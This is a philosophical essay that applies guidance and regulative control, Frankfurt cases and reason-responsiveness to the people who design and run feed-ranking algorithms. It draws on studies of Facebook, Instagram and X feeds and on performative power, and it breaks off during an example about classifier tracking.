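# Guidance control and regulative control over algorithmic systems: what owners and engineers control

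## Two kinds of control and the people who run algorithms

The philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes guidance control from regulative control in his work on free will and moral responsibility. A person has regulative control over an act when she can do it and can also do something else instead. She has guidance control when the act comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons, whether or not she could have done something else. Fischer and Mark Ravizza develop the distinction in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where they argue that moral responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

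They had human beings in mind, but the distinction also applies to algorithmic systems, meaning software that makes or ranks decisions at scale, together with its objective, data and settings. Examples include social media feeds, automated benefit systems and language models. The people and firms that own, design, train, configure or run these systems (their operators) can change how they behave more or less at will, but often cannot say beforehand what a change will do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, have already used one part of the theory, responsiveness to reasons, to work towards design requirements for cars that switch between a human driver and an automatic one.

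### The car that would have gone right anyway

*Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) gives two versions of Fischer's standard illustration, a right turn. In the ordinary version, a driver wants to turn right, turns the wheel, and the car goes right. The car works, and she could have formed the intention to go left. She has guidance control because she guides the car, and regulative control because she also has the power to guide it elsewhere.

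In the next version of the case, the car has a hidden fault that would make it veer right, along the path it actually takes, if she tried to steer in any other direction. She never tries. She turns right for her own reasons, so the fault plays no part, and the wheel and the car move exactly as before. She has lost regulative control but kept guidance control. If a driver had a seizure that threw the wheel over, the car would also go right, but nobody would be guiding it. Fischer says that the driver with the faulty steering controls the car but does not have control *over* it. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) includes a footnote that replaces the fault with a driving instructor who has dual controls and is ready to force the car right if the learner shows any inclination to go another way. This version is more useful for thinking about firms, where the obstacle to acting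 differently is often a person's boss.

The faulty car leaves a gap, though. The driver could still have *decided* to go left, and could have tried, and someone might say that she is responsible because of those leftover options. (John Locke's older example of a man who chooses to stay in a room, not knowing that the door is locked, has the same gap: he could have tried the handle.)

Harry Frankfurt's cases, from 1969, are meant to close it. In the basic form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out, a man called Jones is considering some act. Another man, Black, wants Jones to do it and can interfere with his deliberation to make sure that he does. Black would rather not interfere, so he watches and will step in only if Jones shows some sign of not going ahead. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done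 otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

If that is right, responsibility cannot depend on having an alternative, because Jones has none. Guidance control depends instead on how the act actually came about. Fischer holds fixed the kind of process that led to the act, which he calls the "mechanism" (meaning little more than "way"), and checks whether the agent, using that same mechanism, would act differently in a range of situations that gave him good reason to. Jones's ordinary deliberation passes this test. Black's interference would have been a different mechanism, so it does not affect the result. Responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, and Fischer requires a "moderate" amount. He also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own, because someone could secretly stimulate a person's brain so that she responded well to reasons.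 On Fischer's view, an agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for acting from it.

Some critics of these cases point out that Jones keeps some freedom, since he might have given the sign that would have made Black intervene. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and replies that an alternative must be robust to ground responsibility, which an event that is accidental from the agent's own point of view is not. The harder objection is a dilemma about how Black knows what Jones will do. If an earlier sign causally guarantees Jones's choice, anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Jones may still be able to choose otherwise. Philosophers have built more elaborate cases to avoid both problems, but the debate continues.

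In 2006, Frankfurt made the more modest point that making an act unavoidable is different from bringing it about. This distinction holds even if the dilemma stands, and it is most of what one needs to discuss operators. Even if a feed would have filled up with quarrels whoever had designed it, somebody still designed it in a particular way, for reasons.

### What an operator handles

A feed ranker is the software that puts posts in order before a user sees them. The one below is a simplified version of a common design, and it will serve as the running example:

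score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × P(share)

Each P is the estimated probability that this user will react to this post in a particular way. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much that reaction counts. The software scores every candidate post and shows the highest-scoring ones first.

In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10. A cousin's holiday photograph has a probability of 0.30 for a like, 0.02 for a comment and 0.01 for a share, so it scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.50. An argumentative post about a local election has probabilities of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.02, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.65 and ranks first. If an engineer cuts the comment weight from 5 to 1 and changes nothing else, the photograph's score drops to 0.42 and the election post's to 0.33, so the photograph ranks first.

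The formula follows one that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructs in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He drew on Facebook's public descriptions and on leaked internal documents, few of which date from after the first half of 2020. The formula is therefore useful for reasoning about rankers, but it doesn't show what any platform runs today. In a ranker of this type, people set some parts and a model learns others from records of what users did.

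| Part of the ranker | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Objective: which reactions count at all | People choose it |
| Weights: w1, w2, w3 | People set them by hand |
| Data | People choose what to record; users supply the behaviour |
| Probabilities: P(like), P(comment), P(share) | A model learns them from the data |
| Exceptions: demotions, variety rules | People write the rules; learned classifiers often pick out the posts |

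The choice of training data is an easily overlooked decision. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched rather than on thumbs-up clicks because they had far more records of watching. They could make that choice without judging which videos were good, but it still shaped what the model learned.

Exceptions also matter. Before scoring, a quick filter cuts the possible posts to a few hundred. After scoring, further rules stop one prolific poster from filling the screen, or push down a post that a classifier has marked as probable hate speech. Facebook's formula also had a multiplier for how close the user was to the poster. The model could in principle have learned this itself, and Narayanan reads the multiplier as a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family, even if this somewhat reduced short-term engagement.

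The division between what engineers set and what models learn has changed over time. Around 2010, Facebook ranked posts with a formula that used no machine learning. Engineers decided how much photographs should count against text, and a hand-written rule estimated how much a user cared about a given friend. Learned probabilities later took over most of that work. They gave finer results, since a model can favour photographs for one user and events for another, but left engineers with fewer settings to adjust. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci thinks this sort of trade is a paradox, because people hand control to software that is better at the job than they are in order to get more control over the result. *Responsibility beyond Control* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2023) opens with his remark, which describes the history of the feed rather well.

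### Who holds which wheel

"The company controls the feed" is true of the company as a whole, but it helps to specify who does what. There are at least four candidates for who exercises that control.

The owner can sell the firm, fund it or replace the people at the top. An executive picks the objective and approves or blocks a launch. An engineer trains the models and sets the weights, within the limits the executive allows. A reviewer judges individual cases by labelling posts, hearing appeals or, in a benefits agency, signing off on decisions about claimants. These judgements may also become data for the next model. Users and advertisers also influence the feed, often strongly, but they are not operators.

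None of the four sets the value of P(comment) for a particular user and post, although the engineer can retrain the model that produces it.

Different people can have the two kinds of control. Suppose the engineer lowers the comment weight to 1 because she thinks the feed has become too quarrelsome. Unknown to her, the executive had already settled on 1 and would have overruled any other value. This case works like the car with dual controls. The engineer had guidance control, since she made the change for her own reasons, but she had no power to make it come out differently. That power, regulative control, belonged to the executive, who never touched the weight. Asking which of them "really" controlled it conflates the two kinds of control.

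### The process and what comes of it

So far we have discussed control over a weight. People outside the firm care about the outcomes, such as what users see, whether they fight, and whether they believe something false about a vaccine. Control over a process differs from control over its outcomes, and Fischer and Ravizza have an account of how the two connect.

Fischer splits the path to an outcome into two stages. The inner stage runs from the agent's mechanism to a movement of her body, and it must be responsive to reasons in the way already described. The outer stage runs from that movement to an event in the world, and it must be sensitive to the movement. Roughly, this means that a different movement would have led to a different result if the same type of process had occurred and any rival causes that did not in fact operate had stayed inactive. An agent has guidance control of an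 outcome only when both stages meet these conditions.

One of Fischer's examples shows that the inner stage can work when the outer stage does not. John sees a child struggling in the water, thinks that he could easily save it, and walks on because he cannot be bothered. He does not know that the child is about to go under, and it drowns one second later. Fischer concludes that John may well be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. John's inner stage worked, though it reflects badly on him, but his outer stage did not, because nothing he did with his body could have got the child out in time.

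For the feed, the inner stage is the engineer's reasoning about w2 and her typing of a new value. The outer stage is everything that follows. The formula reorders millions of feeds, users react to the new order, posters notice what now does well and write more of it, and the model trains on the result. The reordering is reliable because it is just arithmetic, but Narayanan doubts that engineers control the later steps. He writes that how much control they have over the effects of these systems is debatable, and that his own view is "very little". In his small simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting the chance that a user sees the post by 10% barely changed how far it travelled, while cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. The simulation is a toy model, and he says the exact numbers are unimportant, but it shows how an outcome can depend on a setting without changing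 in proportion to it.

The outer stage has another difficulty when several people act at once. Van de Poel and Sand discuss Gunnar Björnsson's case of three people who, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of some substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it, so the lake would still have been poisoned if one of them had held back. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, none of the three has guidance control of the poisoning, which seems wrong. Van de Poel and Sand suggest requiring only that the person's act make the difference in at least one possible situation, but they admit that this may be too weak. The same problem can arise on a large platform when three teams each ship a change in the same month and any two of the changes would have been enough to make the feed worse.

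One way to handle a gap between process and outcome is to ask operators to supervise the process. In Robert Goodin's account of "seeing to it" that something happens, which van de Poel and Sand adopt, the responsible person satisfies herself that some process will bring the result about, checks now and then that it is still working as expected, and alters or replaces it when it is not. She need not produce the result herself, and it may fail to occur even if she does all of this properly. According to van de Poel and Sand, guaranteeing the result in all circumstances would take regulative control, which is a lot to ask of anybody. But Goodin's supervisor does need some idea of what "working as expected" looks like.

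The theory does not separate knowledge from control cleanly. Fischer treats knowledge as a separate component of responsibility, but the 1998 book, as van de Poel and Sand quote it, makes some foresight part of control itself. For an outcome that includes how it came about ("the mayor was killed by me", as against "the mayor was killed"), an agent has guidance control only if it is reasonable to expect her to believe that the outcome "will (or may)" result from her act. When the act is changing a number in a ranking formula, there is a large difference between expecting her to believe that an outcome will result and expecting her to believe that it may.

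The driver in Fischer's car may know nothing about how steering works, but she knows that turning the wheel to the right takes the car to the right. An engineer who changes w2 also affects what the system does, and she makes the change for reasons. Does this count as control if she can neither explain nor predict the result?

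## Could the operator have chosen otherwise, and would the outcome have changed?

An engineer who cannot predict what a new comment weight will do may still have had a choice about it, and her choice may still have made a difference. For an operator to have regulative control over an outcome, three things must be true:

1. Another option existed.
2. The operator could take it.
3. The outcome would then have been different.

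Philosophers call the last condition counterfactual dependence: an outcome depends on a choice if a different choice would have produced a different outcome.

Each condition can fail while the others are met. Suppose a platform wants to demote false health claims in a language for which nobody has built a working classifier. The executives would approve one and it would help, but none exists. Now suppose the classifier exists and works, and an engineer wants to turn it on, but only a vice-president can authorise the launch and he has refused. The engineer lacks control here, though the firm has it.

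An engineer can choose otherwise without changing the outcome. In the invented ranker from the previous section, she is free to cut the share weight from 10 to 9, and she does. The holiday photograph's score drops from 0.50 to 0.49 and the election post's from 0.65 to 0.63, so the user still sees the election post first.

"We had no choice" can mean that no other option existed, that one existed but the operator could not take it, or that taking it would not have changed the outcome. An engineer can say whether an option existed, and an organisation chart shows roughly who could take it. Finding out whether the outcome would have differed usually takes an experiment.

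### The manager and the chief executive

A manager at a social media firm has to choose between engagement ranking, which orders posts by the reactions they are likely to get, and a chronological feed. She thinks about it and picks engagement ranking because she expects users to stay longer. The chief executive had already secretly decided on engagement ranking and would have imposed it that afternoon if she had refused. This case has the same structure as Frankfurt's, with the chief executive in the role of Black.

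The manager, like the engineer whose executive had already settled on a comment weight of 1, has guidance control of her choice but no power over the product. She can't say that the chief executive made her do it, because she would have made the same choice if he had not been involved. The firm has regulative control even though the manager does not, because the chief executive could have picked the chronological feed and users would then have seen something else.

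In the office version, the chief executive would step in only after the manager refused, whereas in the original Black would step in before Jones had refused anything. The manager could therefore have refused deliberately, put her reasons in writing, and resigned. That is much more than the accidental "flicker of freedom" that Fischer dismisses. She may be answerable for not refusing, even though her refusal would not have changed anyone's feed.

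It also matters whether she knows about the plan. If she picks engagement ranking *because* the chief executive would impose it anyway, his wishes are among her reasons, so he is no longer an idle backup and the case is one of ordinary pressure from a boss. Frankfurt's argument needs a backup that plays no part in what happens, but people in firms usually have a fair idea of what the boss wants. I therefore expect clean Frankfurt cases to be rare in offices and mixed ones common.

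The chief executive may also face someone in Black's position, such as a board that would replace him if he chose the chronological feed. Regulative control then lies further up the chain, but someone still has it. At the top, though, somebody will argue that the market would have produced the same outcome whatever the firm did.

### If a rival would have done it anyway

Suppose the chief executive does choose the chronological feed. Users find it dull, leave for a rival that ranks by engagement, and quarrel there just as much. He was able to choose a different feed, but his choice didn't change the total amount of quarrelling.

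Unlike the chief executive in the manager's case, the rival does not overrule anyone. The firm can still run whatever feed it likes and decide what happens on its own service. It has lost only the power to change the total. It also keeps guidance control of the quarrels its own feed causes, because Fischer and Ravizza's test for outcomes leaves out alternative causes that did not operate.

The claim that a rival would have filled the gap needs empirical evidence, which people who make the claim often don't provide. They need to show that users would have left, that enough of them would have gone to the same sort of feed, and that the feed would have affected them in the same way. A measure of how much a firm's choice changes people's behaviour, given their other options, helps here.

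### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose such a measure. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in users' behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U, \|U\| | The people who use the system, and how many of them there are |
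| u | One of those people |
| z(u) | Data about that person under the current algorithm, such as minutes a day spent on political posts |
| F, f | The changes that the firm could make, and one of them |
| z_f(u) | What the same data would be if the firm made change f |
| dist | The distance between the two; for minutes, the size of the difference |
| E | The expected value, because people's responses are partly a matter of chance |
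| sup | The supremum, roughly the maximum: the firm's most powerful available change sets the value |

Suppose a platform has three users, who spend 10, 20 and 30 minutes a day on political posts. One possible change would make these times 8, 18 and 31 minutes. The differences are 2, 2 and 1, so the average difference is about 1.7 minutes. Another change would make the times 20, 10 and 30 minutes, with differences of 10, 10 and 0 and an average of about 6.7. If the firm has only these two options, P is the larger average, about 6.7 minutes.

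The second change leaves the total at 60 minutes. A firm can have a lot of power over individuals even when the overall average does not change, because the formula counts movement in either direction. It does not measure whether the movement is good or bad. Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as distinct, and think that inferring one from the other requires further argument.

The formula covers two of the three conditions. F lists the options that exist, and the distance measures how much the outcome would differ. But the formula treats the firm as a single chooser, so it doesn't represent the manager and the chief executive separately.

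Because P is a maximum, measuring the effect of any one change gives a lower bound on it. An investigator does not need to know the firm's aims or competitors. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, which found that showing an advert in the top slot instead of the one below added 0.0048 clicks per showing. The average in the lower slot was about 0.023, so the top slot raised clicks by 21%. The firm that ranks the adverts therefore has at least that much power over clicks, assuming that what one person sees does not affect what another clicks. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the measure can be used both to ask what a platform could do and to estimate the effect of something it has already done.

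Performative power also affects a firm's incentive to steer people. A firm can make its predictions more accurate by learning what people already do, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra gain from steering is at most a fixed multiple of the firm's performative power, P, so a firm with almost none has little reason to steer.

They also prove results that bear on the rival argument. Even without a direct competitor, the firm's power P is limited because users can do something else: P ≤ 2L × Δγ. Here Δγ is how much more the service is worth to a user than her best alternative, and L is the most her behaviour can shift, on the chosen measure of distance, per unit of cost to her. If the service is worth no more than the alternative, the firm has no power.

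In the model, when two firms compete, each has exactly zero performative power. For example, two video platforms might each set a standard that creators must meet to be promoted, with creators going wherever the standard is lower. Competition pushes both standards down to the lowest level at which a platform does not lose money. If one platform then raises its standard, creators use the other without changing their videos.

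This result does not fully prove that "somebody else would have done it", for two reasons. First, the model includes only options that do not make the firm a loss, so the zero means that the firm could not *profitably* make a difference. A platform that lowered its bar further could still change what creators do, at a loss. Second, the model assumes that firms are perfect substitutes, which real platforms are not, because people have friends and followers on them.

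The other limit is that the firms could act together. When several firms split the users evenly, each has only a share of a monopolist's power, but if they all collude, their combined power equals the monopolist's. Each firm can truthfully say that its own choice made little difference, even though the choice they all made had a large effect.

### Taking people off the algorithm

The direct way to test whether an outcome depends on an algorithm is to change the algorithm for some people and not for others. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Outside academics ran it in partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited consenting American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds, then randomly moved some to a feed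 that showed the newest posts first and left the others on the usual algorithm. The treatment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. People on the chronological feeds also spent much less time on the platforms. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues, or affective polarization, meaning how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

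In a blog post on this and two related experiments, Cunningham (2023) puts the effects on affective polarization at less than 0.03 standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.03. For comparison, affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. On average, the surveys reached people after only about a month and a half of treatment.

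Another reason these small effects don't settle whether Meta's choice of ranking mattered is that the researchers changed the participants' feeds but not their friends'. In Hardt and colleagues' formula, z_f(u) is what a person would do if the firm changed the algorithm for everybody. Kevin Munger, in his newsletter *Never Met a Science*, argues that social media has its largest effects through the people who make the content, who respond to what their audience rewards. These creators have no reason to post differently when only a few scattered users get a chronological feed.

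Cunningham guesses that the aggregate effect is 10 or 20 times larger than experiments like these would measure. He still doubts that social media explains most of the rise in American polarization, because the rise began some 20 years before social media and other countries have not consistently seen a similar one. I find both judgments persuasive. The experiments are weak evidence against a large effect, and the timing and the comparison with other countries are better evidence against one.

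The experiment also offers some support for the rival argument. According to Iyer, people who were moved to the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, so part of their attention went from one company's ranker to another's. Nobody measured whether the other rankers had the same effects on them.

### The comparison that moved

While the experiment was running, Meta also made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ordinary algorithm around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, even though the changes altered the feed that the study compared with the chronological one.

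Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological feed. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views on the algorithmic feed fell by around 24% during a period that overlaps with the experiment.

For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 59, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes had cut this content by 24% throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 units, a gap of 22%. This estimate is rough, and the real correction is uncertain. The changes began only around the start of November, according to a press release from University College Dublin. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the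 drop.

The dispute is mainly about what people saw, so it casts less doubt on the finding about attitudes. It does weaken any claim that Facebook's *normal* ranking protected people from misinformation as well as the study suggested. It also provides decent evidence that Meta had regulative control over exposure, because Meta could switch to another ranker and what users saw seems to have changed when it did. The evidence for that change is a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker than a randomised one.

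### Putting people on it

Guess and colleagues took people off an algorithmic feed they were already using, but did not test moving people onto one for the first time. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test switching in either direction without the company's help.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one. About 85% said they had stuck to their assigned feed most or all of the time. The table gives the average effects of each switch, in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed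 there.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | +0.002 |

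Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except partisanship and polarization, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. For example, among people who started on the chronological feed, about 25% of those moved to the algorithm thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

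If switching the algorithm off had fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined measure would have moved by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.017, and its reported P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a full reversal. A small sample doesn't explain the asymmetry, since three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the asymmetry "the most striking finding" in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026).

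Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of it. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts and kept following them. To check this, the researchers looked at what people's chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithm had chronological feeds with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off therefore restores chronological sorting, but users still follow the accounts they added while it was on.

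The explanation is plausible but not certain. People had chosen their starting feeds or kept the default, and those who chose the chronological feed may be easier to influence for reasons the researchers could not observe. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other measured traits did not remove the asymmetry.

Gauthier and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarized, as one would expect if the accounts they followed were polarizing them. Cunningham had already questioned that reading, noting that much of the effect came from a question about what news people had seen, and that the experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization.

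Neither switch on X affected partisanship or affective polarization, but another change to the same platform did. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rerank posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 X users for 10 days. The chronological feed is only one member of F, so even if turning the algorithm off makes no difference, another option open to the operator might.

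### Undoing a choice

The asymmetry on X means that opinions could have been different if the operator had never introduced the algorithm, even if withdrawing it now would not change them. An experiment that switches an algorithm off tests the effect of withdrawing it, so a null result does not rule out an effect of introducing it. The null result on Facebook and Instagram therefore cannot show whether Meta's original decision to rank feeds made a difference to anyone's politics. The X result also may not carry over to a platform with different content, owners and users.

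Regulative control over an outcome can also be lost. Suppose the manager launches engagement ranking, changes her mind a year later, and this time the chief executive agrees. She can restore the chronological feed, but if her users behave like those on X, many of the opinions that the ranking shifted will not shift back. She may have stronger options, such as prompting users to review the accounts they follow, though Gauthier and colleagues did not test any. If none of them works, she can truthfully say that she can't undo the shift in opinions, but that does not excuse the launch, when she or the chief executive could still have prevented the shift.

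## Responding to reasons: the operator, the firm and the system

The manager who launched engagement ranking had guidance control of that decision only if the process that produced it responded to reasons. Suppose an analyst had shown her before the launch that the new ranking would fill people's feeds with quarrels. Would she have seen this as a good enough reason to hold back, and if so, would she have held back?

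Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness to reasons into two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise a reason as sufficient, and reactivity is the ability to act on that reason. A manager who cannot see why anybody would mind a quarrel lacks receptivity. A manager who agrees with an analyst's advice not to launch, but launches anyway because she dreads telling her boss, has recognised the reason but not acted on it.

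### How much responsiveness is enough

A strongly responsive process would recognise every sufficient reason to act differently, and would act on it. A theory of responsibility should not require this, because doing so would excuse ordinary wrongdoers, who routinely ignore sufficient reasons.

A weakly responsive process would respond to at least one sufficient reason. Fischer and Ravizza use the example of a basketball ticket to show that this is too little. A woman would refuse to buy the ticket at $1,000 but would buy it at $2,000. She responds to one good reason not to buy, but anyone who finds $1,000 too much should also find $2,000 too much. Her pattern is too erratic for us to credit her with much control over what she buys.

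In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza settle on an intermediate standard of responsiveness to reasons. It requires more of an agent in recognizing reasons than in acting on them.

| Responsiveness | Reasons the process would recognise | Reasons it would act on |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every sufficient reason | Every sufficient reason |
| Moderate | An understandable pattern of them, including some moral ones | At least one |
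| Weak | At least one | At least one |

The ticket buyer fails the moderate test because she doesn't grasp that if a weaker reason is sufficient, a stronger one must be too.

Organisations can behave like the ticket buyer even when nobody in them does. In a hypothetical benefits agency, software works out how much claimants owe. If a fault affects 50 people, the engineers fix it the same day, but if it affects 50,000, the case goes to the lawyers, who freeze all changes because a correction might look like an admission of liability. The agency responds to the smaller harm but not the larger one. This makes sense if the agency is responding to its legal exposure, but then it isn't responding to what happens to claimants, and moderate responsiveness requires some receptivity to moral reasons.

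### The man who would leave only in a fire

Fischer and Ravizza require much less for acting on reasons than for recognising them. They argue that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a process reacts to one incentive to do otherwise, it can react to any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a little mysterious, and names Gary Watson, Alfred Mele and Michael McKenna among the critics of the contrast between the two requirements.

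Phobias pose a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe an agoraphobic who knows that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street, but whose fear makes this extremely difficult. Fischer and Ravizza want to excuse people like him. However, Mele's version of the agoraphobic would leave his house if it were on fire. If reacting to one incentive shows that he can react to any other, he can also react to the person in the street, and the theory holds him responsible for staying indoors. Watson objects that a man's ability to respond to an extreme incentive doesn't show that he can respond to an ordinary one. McKenna also thinks that weak reactivity is too low a requirement.

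One reply is that the fire sets off a different mechanism. Terror gives the man a strength that his ordinary deliberation lacks, so we can't infer anything about that deliberation from how he behaves in a fire. This preserves the verdict, but the verdict then depends on where one mechanism stops and another starts, and the theory has no exact rule for that. A simpler repair is to require reactions to a fair range of reasons, which most ordinary wrongdoers would still show.

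The stricter requirement is awkward for firms because a platform that would drop a harmful ranking only under a court order might fail it, and so escape responsibility by being stubborn. But unlike the phobic, who did not choose his phobia, the platform's executives wrote its procedures and can rewrite them. Their stubbornness is a poor excuse if they could have designed a responsive process instead.

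### Which mechanism, when a firm runs an algorithm

In Frankfurt's example, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, because Black was ready to intervene. Fischer and Ravizza therefore test whether Jones's deliberation responds to reasons, rather than whether Jones does.

McKenna and others have since built versions of the theory around agents, partly because it seems odd to attribute a person's powers to a process inside him. These versions still have to explain how Jones can be responsive to reasons when Black is ready to intervene. The natural way is to ask what Jones would do if Black were absent, which makes the agent-based approach similar to the process-based one. The choice between them may matter little for a single person, but a firm runs several processes at once, and these can respond differently to the same reasons.

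Take the ranker with the comment weight, w2, at 5. An internal study finds that the posts with the most comments leave users miserable. There are at least three places to look for responsiveness:

- The engineer reads the study, accepts it and would cut the weight to 1.
- The firm's launch procedure rejects any change that lowers time spent on the platform by more than 1%. The cut would lower it by 2%, so the procedure rejects it.
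- The firm and its software together go on producing the same feed. The software would show fewer of these posts only if misery changed what users clicked on.

The engineer passes the test easily. In the study, the procedure responds only to reasons about time spent, and the combination does no better.

Which mechanism to test depends on the behaviour in question. The launch procedure kept the weight at 5, so we would test that procedure to find out whether the firm had guidance control of the weight. For the order of posts in somebody's feed, the mechanism is the procedure and the software together. For the engineer's own actions, such as reporting the study or burying it, the mechanism is her judgement. To find out whether a real company such as Meta has a procedure like this one, we would have to look at what it did when its own research showed harm.

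Organisations often test the wrong mechanism when they assign responsibility. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), they tend to hold responsible the engineer who approved the action, was monitoring the system or was on call. That person may have lacked the authority to halt anything, the tools to change the system, or the time to act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends listing what each accountable role can change and moving responsibility to the role that already has the controls.

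### Treating the firm as an agent

If the launch procedure is the mechanism, it may belong to the firm in the way that deliberation belongs to a person. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this sort of view in *Group Agency* (2011).

Three executives must decide whether to launch a new feature. Company policy is to launch any feature that will raise revenue and is safe for teenagers.

| | Will it raise revenue? | Is it safe? | Should we launch? |
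|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the executives think the feature will raise revenue, most think it is safe, and most think the firm should not launch it. Together, these three judgements contradict the policy, although each executive's own views are consistent. If the committee votes on the first two questions and applies the policy to decide the third, it will launch a feature that two of its three members oppose.

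A group that wants consistent judgements therefore can't always follow the majority on each question. List and Pettit infer that we can't always work out a group's judgement on a question from its members' judgements on that question alone, and that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right. They also think such a group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about its options, and has the control needed to choose between them.

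The main objection to saying that the firm itself has control is that individual people take every action. Executives vote, someone writes the policy, and an engineer switches the feature on. Once each of them has answered for their part, nothing seems left for the firm to have controlled, and blaming the firm may let them escape blame.

List and Pettit reply that both a firm and its members can have control. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, a particular molecule may cause the crack, but the heat made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a firm can be organised so that somebody will launch the feature, whoever that is. The firm is then to blame as well as its members.

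The reply is convincing about control, because replacing the engineer would not have stopped the launch. It is less convincing as a defence of blaming firms, since a critic can still ask what it means for a company to deserve anything. We can test a firm's procedure without settling that question, as long as the procedure takes in evidence and produces decisions. The test is to ask what it would have decided on different evidence.

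### From responsiveness to tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the machine in the mechanism. They are mainly concerned with autonomous weapons, and want to say what "meaningful human control" over such weapons would be. They treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and then adapt Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to the whole process. Responsiveness to reasons becomes *tracking*: the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant human reasons and with the relevant facts. (A second condition, tracing, concerns the people who understand the system.)

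The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt, a viewer watches a Wimbledon final on television, sees Federer reach match point against Nadal, and switches off, sure that Federer is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the channel is showing last year's final between the same two players. Play resumes later and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true, and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know that Federer has won, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

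To rule out such luck, Nozick uses subjunctive conditionals, which are statements about what would happen if things were different. For a method of finding out whether something, P, is the case, there are two:

1. If P were false, the method would not indicate that P is true.
2. If P were true, the method would indicate that P is true.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply them to a classifier trained to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. In the training photographs, most of the wolves stand in snow and the huskies do not. The classifier sorts new photographs correctly, but it does so by detecting snow. Let P be "this animal is a wolf".

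| Photograph | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Correct |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Correct |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | Breaks the first conditional |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Breaks the second conditional |

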